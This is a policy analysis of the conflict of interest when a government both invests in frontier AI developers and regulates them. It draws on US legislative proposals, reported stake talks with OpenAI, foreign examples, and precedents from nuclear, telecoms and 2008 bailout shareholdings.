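The SAFE AI Act would give Commerce the most authority. Through CAISI, the department could impose limits on the growth of the capabilities of a company's models, or on the resources used to develop them. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

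Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt a model. During those 18 months, the strongest new power would belong to the cabinet member who also promotes AI exports and oversees the government's investment in Intel.

Placing the regulator in Commerce leaves the secretary in charge of both promotion and regulation. Hashim and colleagues mention no provision in any of the three proposals that would separate the regulator from the department's promotional offices. Even if one of the proposals does include such a provision, the separation would be internal to the department, like the AEC's after 1961.

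Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary, who is in charge of promotion, would also appoint the head of the regulator. An earlier discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have put CAISI into law under a director appointed by the secretary (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act replaced that director with an under secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the secretary could appoint this person without Senate confirmation, while the president nominates and the Senate confirms every other under secretary of commerce. The post attributes this difference to a quirk of naming carried over from the earlier draft.

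That July version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and already allowed the government to suspend their development as well as their deployment, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter that supported the bill, says this version would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models.

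The revised FRONTIER Act and the two newer proposals would leave stronger state laws in force. This matters for the conflict of interest because state officials do not answer to the president. If the federal government bought a stake in an AI company and then regulated it leniently, a state with its own frontier AI law could still enforce that law.

There is a practical case for Commerce. CAISI's testers and the officials who handle chip exports already work there, and such experts are scarce, as reactor experts were in the 1950s.

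An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would instead put mandatory testing of frontier AI in the Department of Energy (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were pressing for a vote on AI legislation in September 2026.

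Moving the regulator from the Commerce Department to the Energy Department would replace one set of promotional duties with another. The Energy Department owns no Intel shares, and its national laboratories have long experience with dangerous technology. But it also runs the Genesis Mission, a program begun in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, and it is lending money for reactors that the administration links to data centres' demand for power.

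### Proposals for a federal stake in AI developers

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, privately suggested government ownership to officials before any politician publicly advocated it. In April 2026, according to Lichtenberg, Altman outlined a public wealth fund that would give Americans a share of the growth AI produces.

On 2 June, Sanders announced a bill to create an American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund. The bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, paid in shares. The fund would pay dividends to the public and have votes and seats on the companies' boards. A holding that large would probably give the state control of the companies, so they would count as state-owned enterprises under the OECD's definition.

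Trump took up part of the idea three days later, telling reporters that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He spoke of making Americans partners "in this revolution". Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* describes the stakes he had in mind as voluntary, with the government taking a direct cut of the companies' gains. Earlier on the day Trump spoke, David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had warned that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". Hale (2026) reports in *'It would make 'em rich'* that Trump was still exploring the idea on 22 June.

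The first specific figure came in early July, when the *Financial Times* reported that Altman had discussed giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI. The proposal seems to have been broader, since *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes it as a plan for every leading AI company to give 5 percent of its shares to US sovereign funds. Such stakes would be very large compared with Commerce's other investments. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so 5 percent of it would be worth about $48 billion, more than five times what the government paid for its Intel shares.

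Anthropic does not seem to have made a similar offer. An unnamed source told Reuters that the company and the White House had not discussed a government stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). The report appeared just after Commerce lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models. The source described the situation in early July and did not rule out later talks.

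No federal deal with a frontier developer appears to have followed in the next five months, but commentators began to ask what the companies would want in return. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the regulatory conflict, and *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that AI companies may be looking for insurance against regulation and other threats.

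Some public money has reached Anthropic through state pension funds. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that several of the biggest public pension plans stand to profit from the company well before any of the sovereign fund proposals takes effect. Pension trustees do not write AI rules, so this is a much weaker conflict of interest than a stake held by Commerce. It could still matter in a state that regulates frontier AI and would have to cover a shortfall in its pension fund.

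Foreign governments have gone further than Washington by completing investments in frontier developers. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC co-led Anthropic's funding round in February 2026, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, has invested in OpenAI. But these governments can at most restrict the models in their own small markets, while the companies' main regulators are in the United States.

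### China, South Korea, the European Union and Britain

Government stakes in technology companies are more familiar outside the United States. Electronics360's *The US government is now a quantum VC* (2026) mentions that China, France and Germany had already taken them. International meetings on AI have also shifted from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

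China comes closest to having all three levels of the conflict in frontier AI. Funds backed by the cities of Hangzhou and Zhuhai invested in Zhipu, a leading model developer, in early 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China makes companies register public chatbots and assess their security before launch. City governments and the national regulator are far apart in the bureaucracy, but the Communist Party's leadership has authority over both and has made AI a national priority.

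In South Korea, the same ministry supports frontier AI developers and regulates them. In August 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams to build Korean frontier models and offered them computing power and data. It dropped two of them after a first evaluation in January 2026. The ministry also enforces most of the country's AI Basic Act, which came into force that same month. The Act sets safety duties for models trained with the most computing power and lets the minister investigate companies and order corrections. Fines are capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry promised not to impose them for at least a year.

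Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister appointed in 2025, previously led LG AI Research, one of the five teams and one that passed the first elimination round. His background gives him a far better understanding of the technology than most politicians have. But he is now responsible both for selecting companies as the country's best hopes and for deciding whether to enforce safety rules against them. South Korea's arrangement is the closest of these to the old AEC, though the ministry's penalties are much weaker, since it can fine a company only $20,000.

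The European Commission funds AI mainly by paying for computing power and research. In February 2025, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres called gigafactories. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, with enforcement powers from August 2026. It can demand information, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

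The AI Office belongs to the Commission's digital department, which also runs much of the funding. One executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, has had political responsibility for both since late 2024. The French state has a stake in Mistral, the leading European developer, through Bpifrance, a public investment bank. The Commission does not own Mistral, and France's president cannot appoint or dismiss the head of the AI Office. France does have a say in EU legislation, though. During the AI Act negotiations in 2023, several months after Bpifrance had invested, France pressed for lighter rules on general-purpose models.

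Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology includes both the Sovereign AI Unit, which can invest in British AI companies, and the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. The unit was created in 2025 with up to £500 million. The institute relies on developers' cooperation and, at least until early 2026, had no statutory power to block a release.

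The department has also combined the two interests in its dealings with American companies. In July 2025, the technology secretary signed an agreement with OpenAI that covered possible investment in British data centres and closer work with the institute on security. The agreement was not binding, and the institute has published unflattering findings about leading models' safeguards. But if the institute found something alarming in an OpenAI model, the same secretary of state would hear about both the danger and any investment that might be at risk.

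| Government | Form of investment | Overseeing body | Common superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Shares in Intel; planned stakes in nine quantum companies; stakes in AI developers only proposed | Commerce, through export controls and CAISI; the Super Intelligence Force | Commerce Secretary for the department's roles; the president for all of them |
| China | City-backed funds' shares in Zhipu | Cyberspace Administration of China | Communist Party leadership |
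| South Korea | Computing power and data for chosen developers | Ministry of Science and ICT | Science minister |
| European Union | Funding for research and computing centres; French public investment in Mistral | European Commission's AI Office | Executive vice-president for technology, for the Commission's own funding; none for the French stake |
| United Kingdom | Sovereign AI Unit, with up to £500 million | AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement | Technology secretary |

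## Would a financial stake make a government less willing to limit AI companies?

A stake would probably make a government somewhat less willing to limit AI companies, but a government with a small stake would have less money at risk in its shares than in the taxes it already expects to collect. If a rule cuts a company's value by $100 million, a government with 5 percent of the shares loses $5 million on them. At a tax rate of 21 percent, it also loses about $27 million in future tax. The shares could still matter more politically because people notice them, and rivalry with other countries could matter more than either sum. Much of this is inference, since no government is known to have had to decide whether to halt a frontier model from a company in which it owned a large stake.

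### The fear of leniency

NOTUS first reported the talks about federal stakes in *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. In it, Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a technology advocacy group, warned that the government might avoid imposing or enforcing safety rules because they could lower the value of its investment. An AI developer's value depends heavily on how soon it can train and sell its next model, so limits on training or sales would reduce the value of the public's shares.

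When OpenAI's offer of a 5 percent stake became public in early July 2026, the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). A stake would have given the government a "vested interest" in that decision.

Critics who agree on little else worry that owning a stake in a company would make the government less willing to regulate it. Michael Bloomberg, the media billionaire and former mayor of New York, argued that a stake would turn Washington from a regulator into a profit-seeking investor (Roytburg, 2026, *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan would make ‘George Orwell blush’*). Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, predicted cronyism and regulatory capture (R Street Institute, *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake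 in OpenAI*). Two former officials who ran the CHIPS program under President Biden asked whether, after the Intel deal, policymakers would set chip strategy "as national stewards or as corporate shareholders" (quoted in Avi-Yonah, 2026, *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*).

Some also suspect that companies are offering shares in exchange for leniency. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, supports limited public stakes but warns that they could become "political insurance", because giving up a little equity may cost a company less than harsh regulation or a forced break-up. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, dismissed small voluntary stakes as "tip money" and wants the government to take stakes of as much as 50% in the companies.

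Giving the government a 5 percent stake is an expensive way for a company to avoid a single rule. If the company would otherwise be certain to face a rule that cuts its value by 10 percent, its shareholders come out ahead only if the gift reduces the chance of that rule to about 53 percent or less. The bargain looks better if the gift also protects the company from other rules or brings in business. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby suspects that OpenAI is short of money and wants investors to believe that the government will help it win contracts.

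A government could also use its regulatory power to obtain shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who led the June export controls on Anthropic, had been discussing where to put any shares that AI companies gave up, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*. Anthropic was not negotiating a stake, and nothing shows that Lutnick imposed the controls to get one. But a company may find it hard to refuse a request for shares from an official who can halt its products.

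Other critics fear too much government control. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that a government-owned AI could rewrite history and enforce political conformity, as Ma reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026). A government could exert this kind of control and still regulate leniently. For example, it might overlook a model's ability to help with cyberattacks while pressing the company to change what the model tells voters about the president.

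### The case for public stakes

Senator Bernie Sanders makes the most ambitious case for public ownership. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that AI developers took humanity's accumulated knowledge without paying for it, so the public should share both the wealth and the decisions. His office's press release for the bill, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, adds that Americans must be able to "slow it down". A public commission would vote half of each company's shares and could block decisions that harm people. The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year, initially more than $1,000 per person.

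The bill draws on work by the legal scholars Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who also give a budgetary reason for public stakes. If AI replaces many workers, the government will collect less tax on wages just as more people need public services. Shares in the companies that replace those workers would probably gain value at the same time.

Bloomberg answers that people can buy shares themselves once AI companies go public, and that the government can change the tax code if the companies contribute too little. The second answer is better, because the poorer half of Americans own only about 2.5 percent of the country's wealth, as Mallaby points out, so few of them could buy enough shares to make up for a lost job.

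Supporters of stakes also hope for inside information, votes and public legitimacy. But the passive stake that Intel announced gives the government no inside information and almost no independent vote. According to Latitude Media's *A government stake in AI means taking on the industry’s power problem*, Trump had a similarly passive arrangement in mind for AI companies. A shareholder on those terms could not demand a model's safety tests before its launch or vote to delay it. A regulator with inspection powers could demand the tests and delay the launch without owning any shares.

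It is more plausible that a government stake would give AI companies legitimacy. Kalash argues that these companies want societies to trust them with systems that may shape schools, courts and national security, and that sharing the gains could help them earn that trust. Trump similarly said that if Americans benefit from AI, "they're going to like it better". But 5 percent of an $850 billion company is only about $125 per American, and people may not receive even that soon. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor that he expects no normal dividends from AI companies for a very long time. Avi-Yonah explains that without dividends, the government would have to sell shares to raise money, which would shrink its stake.

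A minority owner can gain more control than its percentage suggests. In 2015, France temporarily raised its stake in Renault from 15 percent to almost 20 percent, which helped it block a resolution backed by the carmaker's board and keep double voting rights for long-term shareholders. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* cites this case to argue against any public stake in AI. It also describes how the Trump administration used its special share in US Steel to keep an Illinois plant open. Both governments relied on extra votes or veto rights, and Intel's terms give the US government neither.

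Avi-Yonah favours a "golden share" in AI developers because it would let the government control them. But Congress could instead give a regulator the power to block a dangerous model, and the main bills before Congress would do this. The safety case for ownership therefore depends on the government using its votes as a shareholder when a regulator would not act. It might do so if the law gave it a clear duty to put safety first.

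The summary of the Sanders bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a seven-member commission in which only one member would represent expertise in AI safety. The commissioners would have to promote public safety, financial solvency, worker welfare, fair competition and environmental sustainability. They would face the conflict of a multiple-purpose regulator, because they could slow a company down but would also run the fund that loses money when they do.

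### How a stake compares with taxes

A government can profit from a company without owning shares in it. Desai, Dyck and Zingales, in *Theft and Taxes*, call the state "de facto the largest minority shareholder" in almost all corporations, because it takes part of their profits in tax. The economist Dean Baker, whom Avi-Yonah discusses, describes the American corporate tax as a partnership. The government takes 21 percent of profits and shares in losses by letting companies deduct them from later profits.

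Investors valued OpenAI at roughly $850 billion in March 2026. A 5 percent stake in a company worth $850 billion would be worth $42.5 billion. If a new safety rule cut the company's value by 10 percent, a public fund with that stake would lose $4.25 billion.

Suppose the company pays 21 percent tax on all its profits. Its shareholders keep 79 cents of every dollar of profit. The $850 billion is the value of those 79 cents, so the government's 21 cents are worth 0.21/0.79 of that, or about $226 billion. The same rule costs the government $22.6 billion in future tax, more than five times the loss on its shares.

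| Government's claim on the company | Value | Loss if the company's value falls by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the shares | $42.5 billion | $4.25 billion |
| Future tax at 21% | $226 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Future tax at 10% | $94 billion | $9.4 billion |
| 50% of the shares | $425 billion | $42.5 billion |

These figures are based on the assumptions that the share price reflects all future profits after tax, that the company pays all its tax to one government at a constant rate, and that the rule reduces profits by the same proportion every year. They exclude taxes on wages and investors' gains, as well as the benefits of the rule, which might include preventing an accident that would destroy the company's value.

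The 21 percent rate is probably too high. In June, Fortune (2026) called the companies under discussion "massively unprofitable", and their past losses will reduce their later tax bills. At an effective rate of 10 percent, chosen only for illustration, the tax claim is worth 0.10/0.90 of the share value, or about $94 billion, and the rule costs the government $9.4 billion in tax. A 5 percent stake would increase the government's total loss by 45 percent, compared with 19 percent at the full rate. The stake would be worth more than the tax claim only if the effective rate were below about 4.8 percent.

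Giving the government 5 percent of this company has the same financial effect as raising its tax rate from 21 percent to about 25 percent. The government would therefore have just as much to lose from a safety rule if it replaced the stake with higher taxes, as some critics propose, and raised the same amount from the company's profits.

The tax claim has the advantage of covering every profitable company in the country. If a regulator halts one developer's model and customers switch to an American rival, the government collects more tax from the rival. If rivals pick up 80 percent of the lost profits and pay the same 21 percent rate, the net tax loss falls from $22.6 billion to about $4.5 billion, while the loss on the shares is still $4.25 billion. A stake in that developer would therefore nearly double the cost to the government of an order like the one Commerce sent to Anthropic.

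### Why a small stake may matter beyond its value

A share price can fall within minutes of an announcement, while the lost tax is spread over many years and nobody reports it separately. Politicians already take credit for public shareholdings. The White House promoted the Intel stake as a "direct windfall for American taxpayers", and Trump, citing the deal, said he "should be a stockbroker", according to Axios. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent by July 2026, in a strong market for chipmakers. A president who boasts about such a gain would find it embarrassing to cause a loss.

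Shares can also have named beneficiaries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. With a 5 percent stake in one $850 billion company, a 10 percent fall would cost each American about $12.50, and few voters would notice. But with the Sanders fund, a 10 percent fall would reduce yearly payments from $350 billion to $315 billion, or by about $100 per person, and people might by then rely on the money for health care or housing.

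The fund's managers would notice even a small loss, because protecting its value would be their job. They could lobby against a rule or ask the regulator to wait, whereas no official has the job of defending one company's future tax payments. European telephone companies provide some evidence that ownership matters apart from tax revenue. Governments could tax those companies whether or not they owned them, yet regulators tended to set charges more favorable to the companies where the state owned a larger share. However, few of the stakes were as small as 5 percent.

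Ownership could also make a government more careful. Avi-Yonah argues that voters might blame a government that owned part of an AI company and failed to stop its system from causing serious harm. But a similar fear did not stop the AEC from postponing difficult safety questions. Fear of blame probably makes officials most careful about dangers they expect to materialise while they are still in office.

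Strategic concerns may outweigh all of these sums. Axios describes a worry that Washington is already weakening American developers against China by controlling when they release models, and that worry arose without the government owning shares. If officials believe that a delay could make the country lose its lead, the risk of a public fund losing a few billion dollars will add little to their reluctance to limit AI companies.

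Dependence on a model for defence could make a government even less willing to limit AI companies than a financial stake would. An army that uses a model to plan operations cannot switch it off as easily as a fund can accept a loss. Kalash wants governments that support AI companies to secure guarantees of continued service for critical public systems. Those guarantees are sensible protection if a company fails, but they could make it harder for a regulator to withdraw a dangerous model. Dependence was probably not much of an obstacle when Commerce restricted Anthropic's models, because Trump had already ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

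### One company, every company or a loan

A stake in a single company gives the government a reason to favour it over its rivals. Mallaby cites a *New York Times* report that Lutnick had called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, to urge them to consider Intel when they needed chips. Intel's agreement makes the government a passive owner, but it does not stop a cabinet member from finding customers for the company. In AI, the same preference might lead the government to approve one developer's model faster than a competitor's. Strict regulation of the competitor could also raise the value of the government's shares.

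OpenAI has proposed equal government stakes in every leading American developer to avoid this favouritism. The shares would go to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil revenue, according to CTV News' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*. The fund would lose little if customers moved from one developer to another, so halting a single dangerous model would cost it less than if it held shares only in that model's developer.

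Equal stakes would create a different problem, which the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, calls common ownership. It argues in *AI* that an owner of every large competitor would try to manage the whole industry and might help the existing companies keep newcomers out. It expects this to slow innovation. People who fear a reckless race might welcome the slowdown, since a common owner gains little when one of its companies rushes out a model to take customers from another. But the same owner would lose from any limit on the whole industry, and would have reason to oppose cheap or free models from companies outside the fund.

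A voluntary scheme may not give the government equal stakes in the AI companies. Executives at Microsoft and Meta reacted coolly to the idea in June, Semafor reported, and Anthropic stayed out of the talks. If only OpenAI and a few others took part, the government would still have a financial reason to favour them over their competitors.

Loans give a government another kind of financial stake in a company. A lender does not share in the company's growth, but it can lose money if the company's income drops too far. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that OpenAI had spoken with the US government about possible federal loan support, according to Reuters' *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports* (2026).

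For example, suppose a data centre earns $1.2 billion a year and owes $1 billion a year on a government-guaranteed loan. A rule that reduces its income by 10 percent leaves $1.08 billion, enough to cover the year's loan payments. A rule that reduces it by 25 percent leaves $900 million, and the government has to cover the missing $100 million. A government in this position might accept modest safety rules more readily than a shareholder would, but resist any long pause in training that left the data centre idle.

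The risk depends on whether the data centre has other uses. A public computing centre could switch from training frontier models to medical research or weather forecasting, but a centre designed for one developer may have no other customer able to pay. Loans and shares can also lead to demands for a bailout, and Thierer warns that companies in which the government holds a stake might ask for one if the AI boom collapses. The Sanders bill forbids using its fund to rescue AI companies, though a later Congress could find the money elsewhere.

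### What stakes could mean for international limits

We can only infer how these interests would affect negotiations between countries. The closest case is France, which pushed for lighter EU rules after investing in Mistral. France wanted a strong national AI company anyway, so its shareholding may have made no difference. The case also doesn't show how a government with a stake would negotiate a treaty with a rival power.

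A government that owned part of a leading AI developer would probably try to shape an agreement to limit AI around that company's position. If negotiators were discussing a cap on the size of training runs, the government might propose a limit just above what the company used to train its largest model. That cap would restrict competitors planning larger runs but would barely affect the government's own company at first.

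Owning an equal share of every domestic developer could make a government prefer international limits to national ones. Suppose it owns 5 percent of several companies worth $1.8 trillion in total, a stake of $90 billion. A national limit that sends customers abroad might reduce the companies' value by 20 percent, and the stake would lose $18 billion. If foreign developers accepted the same limit, the companies might lose only 5 percent of their value, and the stake would lose $4.5 billion. These percentages are invented. The same reasoning applies to tax revenue, so a government without a stake could also prefer international limits. In either case, having no limit would still cost the government least, at least in the short run.

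A lender would care more about the timing and type of restriction. It might accept a ban on training larger models if data centres could keep earning money by running existing ones. It would find a sudden pause on all large-scale computing harder to accept, and negotiators might ask for exemptions for facilities that already had public loans.

The US government also has a share of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from AI chip sales to China. TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal* groups this arrangement with the Intel investment. A treaty that restricted those sales would end the government's income from them. The conflict is more direct than with a small shareholding, which would lose only part of its value.

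Other countries would also have to believe that a government that partly owned AI companies would enforce the agreement against them. They might demand stricter inspections, or treat a partly state-owned developer as an arm of its government. A voting stake could help with enforcement, since a state with enough votes could order a company to comply without waiting for new legislation. A passive 5 percent stake would raise the same suspicion without giving the state that control.

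## Which kinds of separation could a co-investing state adopt?

A state that invests in AI companies must decide where to put its regulator and how to hold its shares. Each decision deals with a different conflict, so neither can replace the other. The United States has fewer options than most countries because in June 2026 its Supreme Court ended most of regulators' legal protection against dismissal by the president.

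### Four places to put a regulator

The table starts with the weakest separation.

| Arrangement | Conflict it reduces | Who still oversees both jobs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate offices in one agency | Part of the single-agency conflict | The agency's head | Very little |
| Separate agency in the same department | Single-agency | The minister | Duplicate support staff and some lost coordination |
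| Agency under another minister | Single-agency, and pressure from the promoting minister | The president or cabinet | Departments compete for experts and may withhold data |
| Commission with its own budget and removal protection | Single-agency and most of the common-superior conflict | The legislature, at a distance | Elected politicians cannot easily correct its mistakes |

Internal separation keeps safety reviewers close to the people who know the technology best, which matters most in a new field. When the AEC tried it in 1961, the development side kept control of safety research. A legislature could improve on that by giving the regulatory office its own research budget and forbidding the agency's head to reallocate it. But the head would still have to promote the industry, and would probably still choose who ran the regulatory office.

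A separate agency in the same department can be more independent than it looks if the law limits the minister's power over it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, is a bureau of the Treasury. But the Treasury Secretary may not delay or block its rules, and its money comes from bank fees instead of the department's budget. Because banks can switch to a state charter and stop paying those fees, critics have long suspected the office of treating banks leniently so they don't leave. An AI regulator could charge fees without this problem if companies had no other regulator to switch to.

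A state can move the regulator under a different minister, one with no industry to promote. Japan did this after Fukushima, and it also restricted the new regulator's staff from moving back to the ministries that promoted nuclear power. An official who expects to return to such a ministry has a reason not to annoy it, even if the regulator is formally separate. However, the restriction makes it harder to borrow experts. The prime minister must also settle disputes between the two ministers, and may want the industry to grow as much as the old minister did.

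A protected commission comes closest to removing the common-superior conflict. France's nuclear regulator had most of the features of such a commission when it shut EDF's reactors in 2016, and it could also consult a separate public institute of safety experts. France merged the institute into the regulator in January 2025, as it prepared to build new reactors. The merger put scarce experts in one place, but critics feared that the regulator would lose an independent second opinion.

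All of these arrangements leave the ownership conflict in place but make it harder for the owner to influence the regulator. The strongest telecoms regulators in Europe seem to have limited such influence around 2000.

### Countries with too few experts

Norway traditionally divided responsibility for its oil industry among a state company that produced oil, a ministry that set policy and a directorate that provided oversight and technical expertise. Norway prospered from its oil, and development institutions considered recommending the same division to other countries. However, separation requires enough competent people to staff every body it creates.

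In *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'* (2011), Thurber, Hults and Heller compared ten oil-producing countries and concluded that a country could succeed without this separation. Separation had worked where institutions were capable and political competition was strong. Leaders without serious rivals often managed well with a single body, although that might not last under a new leader. Angola, for example, built a productive industry with almost no formal separation (*Oil and Governance*, 2011).

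Where institutions are weak, the study suggests keeping the jobs together until the country develops more capacity. The hardest cases were countries with lively political competition and weak institutions, where nobody could control the whole industry but the government also struggled to make separate bodies work.

The study measured how well countries developed their oil industries, not how safely they did it. A state company that regulates itself could meet every production target and still have terrible accidents. Norway went further in 2004 by moving safety regulation from the directorate to a new authority, which answered to the labour ministry instead of the oil ministry. The study's ten countries are also too few to isolate the effect of structure from other differences between them.

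Even so, the warning about capacity applies to AI. A government with only a few dozen people who can evaluate a frontier model would gain little by splitting them between two agencies. It could instead place them all at the regulator and let the promotional office read their reports.

### What existing rules require

Article 8(2) of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each country only to take "appropriate steps" to ensure "effective separation". Article 8(1), as reproduced by the IFRC (2020), also requires the regulator to have adequate authority, competence, money and staff. The convention had 95 parties in April 2024 (IAEA, 2024).

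The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires states to separate the functions of regulating and promoting nuclear energy, so a government can argue that two agencies in one ministry are enough. Japan had that arrangement before the Fukushima accident, while it was a party to the convention. Parties review each other's reports every few years, but the convention sets no penalty for ignoring criticism from those reviews.

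EU telecoms law is stricter and deals with ownership directly. Article 6 of the European Electronic Communications Code says that regulators must be "legally distinct from, and functionally independent of" any company that provides networks, equipment or services. A member state that keeps "ownership or control" of an operator must also ensure "effective structural separation" between regulation and the activities that go with ownership. If a government does not comply, the European Commission can take it to court.

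Article 6 may not last in its present form, because the Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act in January 2026 that would replace the code, as Covington's *Seven major changes in the European Commission's proposal* (2026) explains. BEREC (2026), the EU's body of telecoms regulators, welcomed parts of the proposal but stressed the need to protect regulators' independence. A legislature adapting Article 6 for AI should explicitly mention minority stakes, because a government with 5 percent of a developer could say that it neither owns nor controls the company.

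The OECD guidelines on state-owned enterprises are not binding, but they go into more detail about the owner. They recommend separating ownership from regulation and having one body manage the state's shares, or at least coordinate their management. That body should also be separate from any part of the government that is a major customer or supplier of the company. A defence ministry that relied on a developer's models would therefore be a poor choice to hold the state's shares in that developer.

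The guidelines fit small AI stakes less well in other respects. They exclude stakes that bring no control and, normally, companies that the state holds for a limited time after a bankruptcy. They also tell the state to be "an informed and active owner". This suits a government running a railway, but a government that also regulates the company may do better to stay passive.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency's two jobs

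The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which administers the Convention on Nuclear Safety, both promotes nuclear energy and inspects its use. Its statute, in force since 1957, requires it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure that its help serves no military purpose. One director general oversees both the department that helps countries use nuclear technology and the department that inspects them. However, the two are funded differently. Members pay for inspections mainly through compulsory dues, while most of the technical help depends on voluntary contributions. This makes it harder for the promotional side to take money from the inspectors, as the promotional side of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did.

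The IAEA's two jobs also conflict less than the AEC's did. Its inspectors mainly check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and a country can build many reactors without diverting any. Promotion helps the inspectors, because countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections partly in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The conflict would be greater over reactor safety, but there the IAEA mostly writes standards and sends experts to countries that invite them, and it has no power to close a plant.

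The inspections have a mixed record. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared but missed its secret weapons program. They missed it more because they had a limited right to look elsewhere than because of any wish to promote reactors. In 1997, the agency approved a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence might eventually need something like the IAEA. The same bargain could work for AI, with countries accepting limits on training in return for access to models or computing power. But useful and dangerous AI are harder to tell apart than a power reactor and a bomb. The same model might help scientists design medicines and help criminals attack computer networks, so an agency that distributed frontier models would be promoting the technology it inspected.

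It would be safer for one organisation to inspect and another to distribute the benefits. A treaty could still connect them by making a country's access to the benefits depend on the inspectors' findings. The inspectors would need compulsory funding and would have to start with the most advanced countries. The IAEA has never had to start there, since the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily and only at some sites. If governments owned shares in the leading AI developers, the treaty should also bar those governments from voting on findings about their own companies.

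### How Washington held its shares after 2008

The US government tried several ways of holding shares during the financial crisis. More than 700 institutions received support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors*. At most banks, the Treasury bought preferred shares, which normally carried no vote and paid a fixed dividend of 5 percent. The dividend rose to 9 percent after five years, which encouraged banks to buy the shares back.

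With these shares, the government had little control over a bank and little to gain if its profits rose sharply, though it could still lose money if the bank failed. But regulation and investment were not fully separate. Bank regulators advised the Treasury on which banks should receive money, so they had some reason to hope those banks would do well.

The insurer AIG needed a different arrangement because its rescue gave the government almost 80 percent of the votes. In January 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York placed the shares in a trust with three trustees from business. The trust was partly meant to avoid conflicts with the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks and its monetary policy, according to the New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Frequently Asked Questions*. The New York Fed could not tell the trustees how to vote.

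The trust separated control better than it separated interests. The trustees, Considine, Feldberg and Foshee, told a House committee in May 2009 that they had to vote in the Treasury's best interests and aim to maximise the value of the shares. A trustee with that duty should oppose any rule that lowers the share price unless the rule prevents a bigger loss later. The New York Fed appointed the trustees in consultation with the Treasury, and the trustees described in testimony an "open, ongoing dialogue" with its representatives.

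Critics also disliked the terms of the AIG trust. *Flaws in the AIG Trust Agreement*, written testimony to Congress from the Mercatus Center, warned against using the agreement as a model. It examined how the agreement defined the trustees' duties and shielded them from liability.

The U.S. Treasury received 60.8 percent of the reorganised General Motors (GM) in 2009 and managed the shares itself. Its *Obama Administration Auto Restructuring Initiative General Motors Restructuring* (2009) set out four principles for such stakes. The government would sell as soon as practicable, impose any conditions at the start, and then leave the company to run itself. It would vote only on core matters, such as choosing directors, and no government employee would sit on the board.

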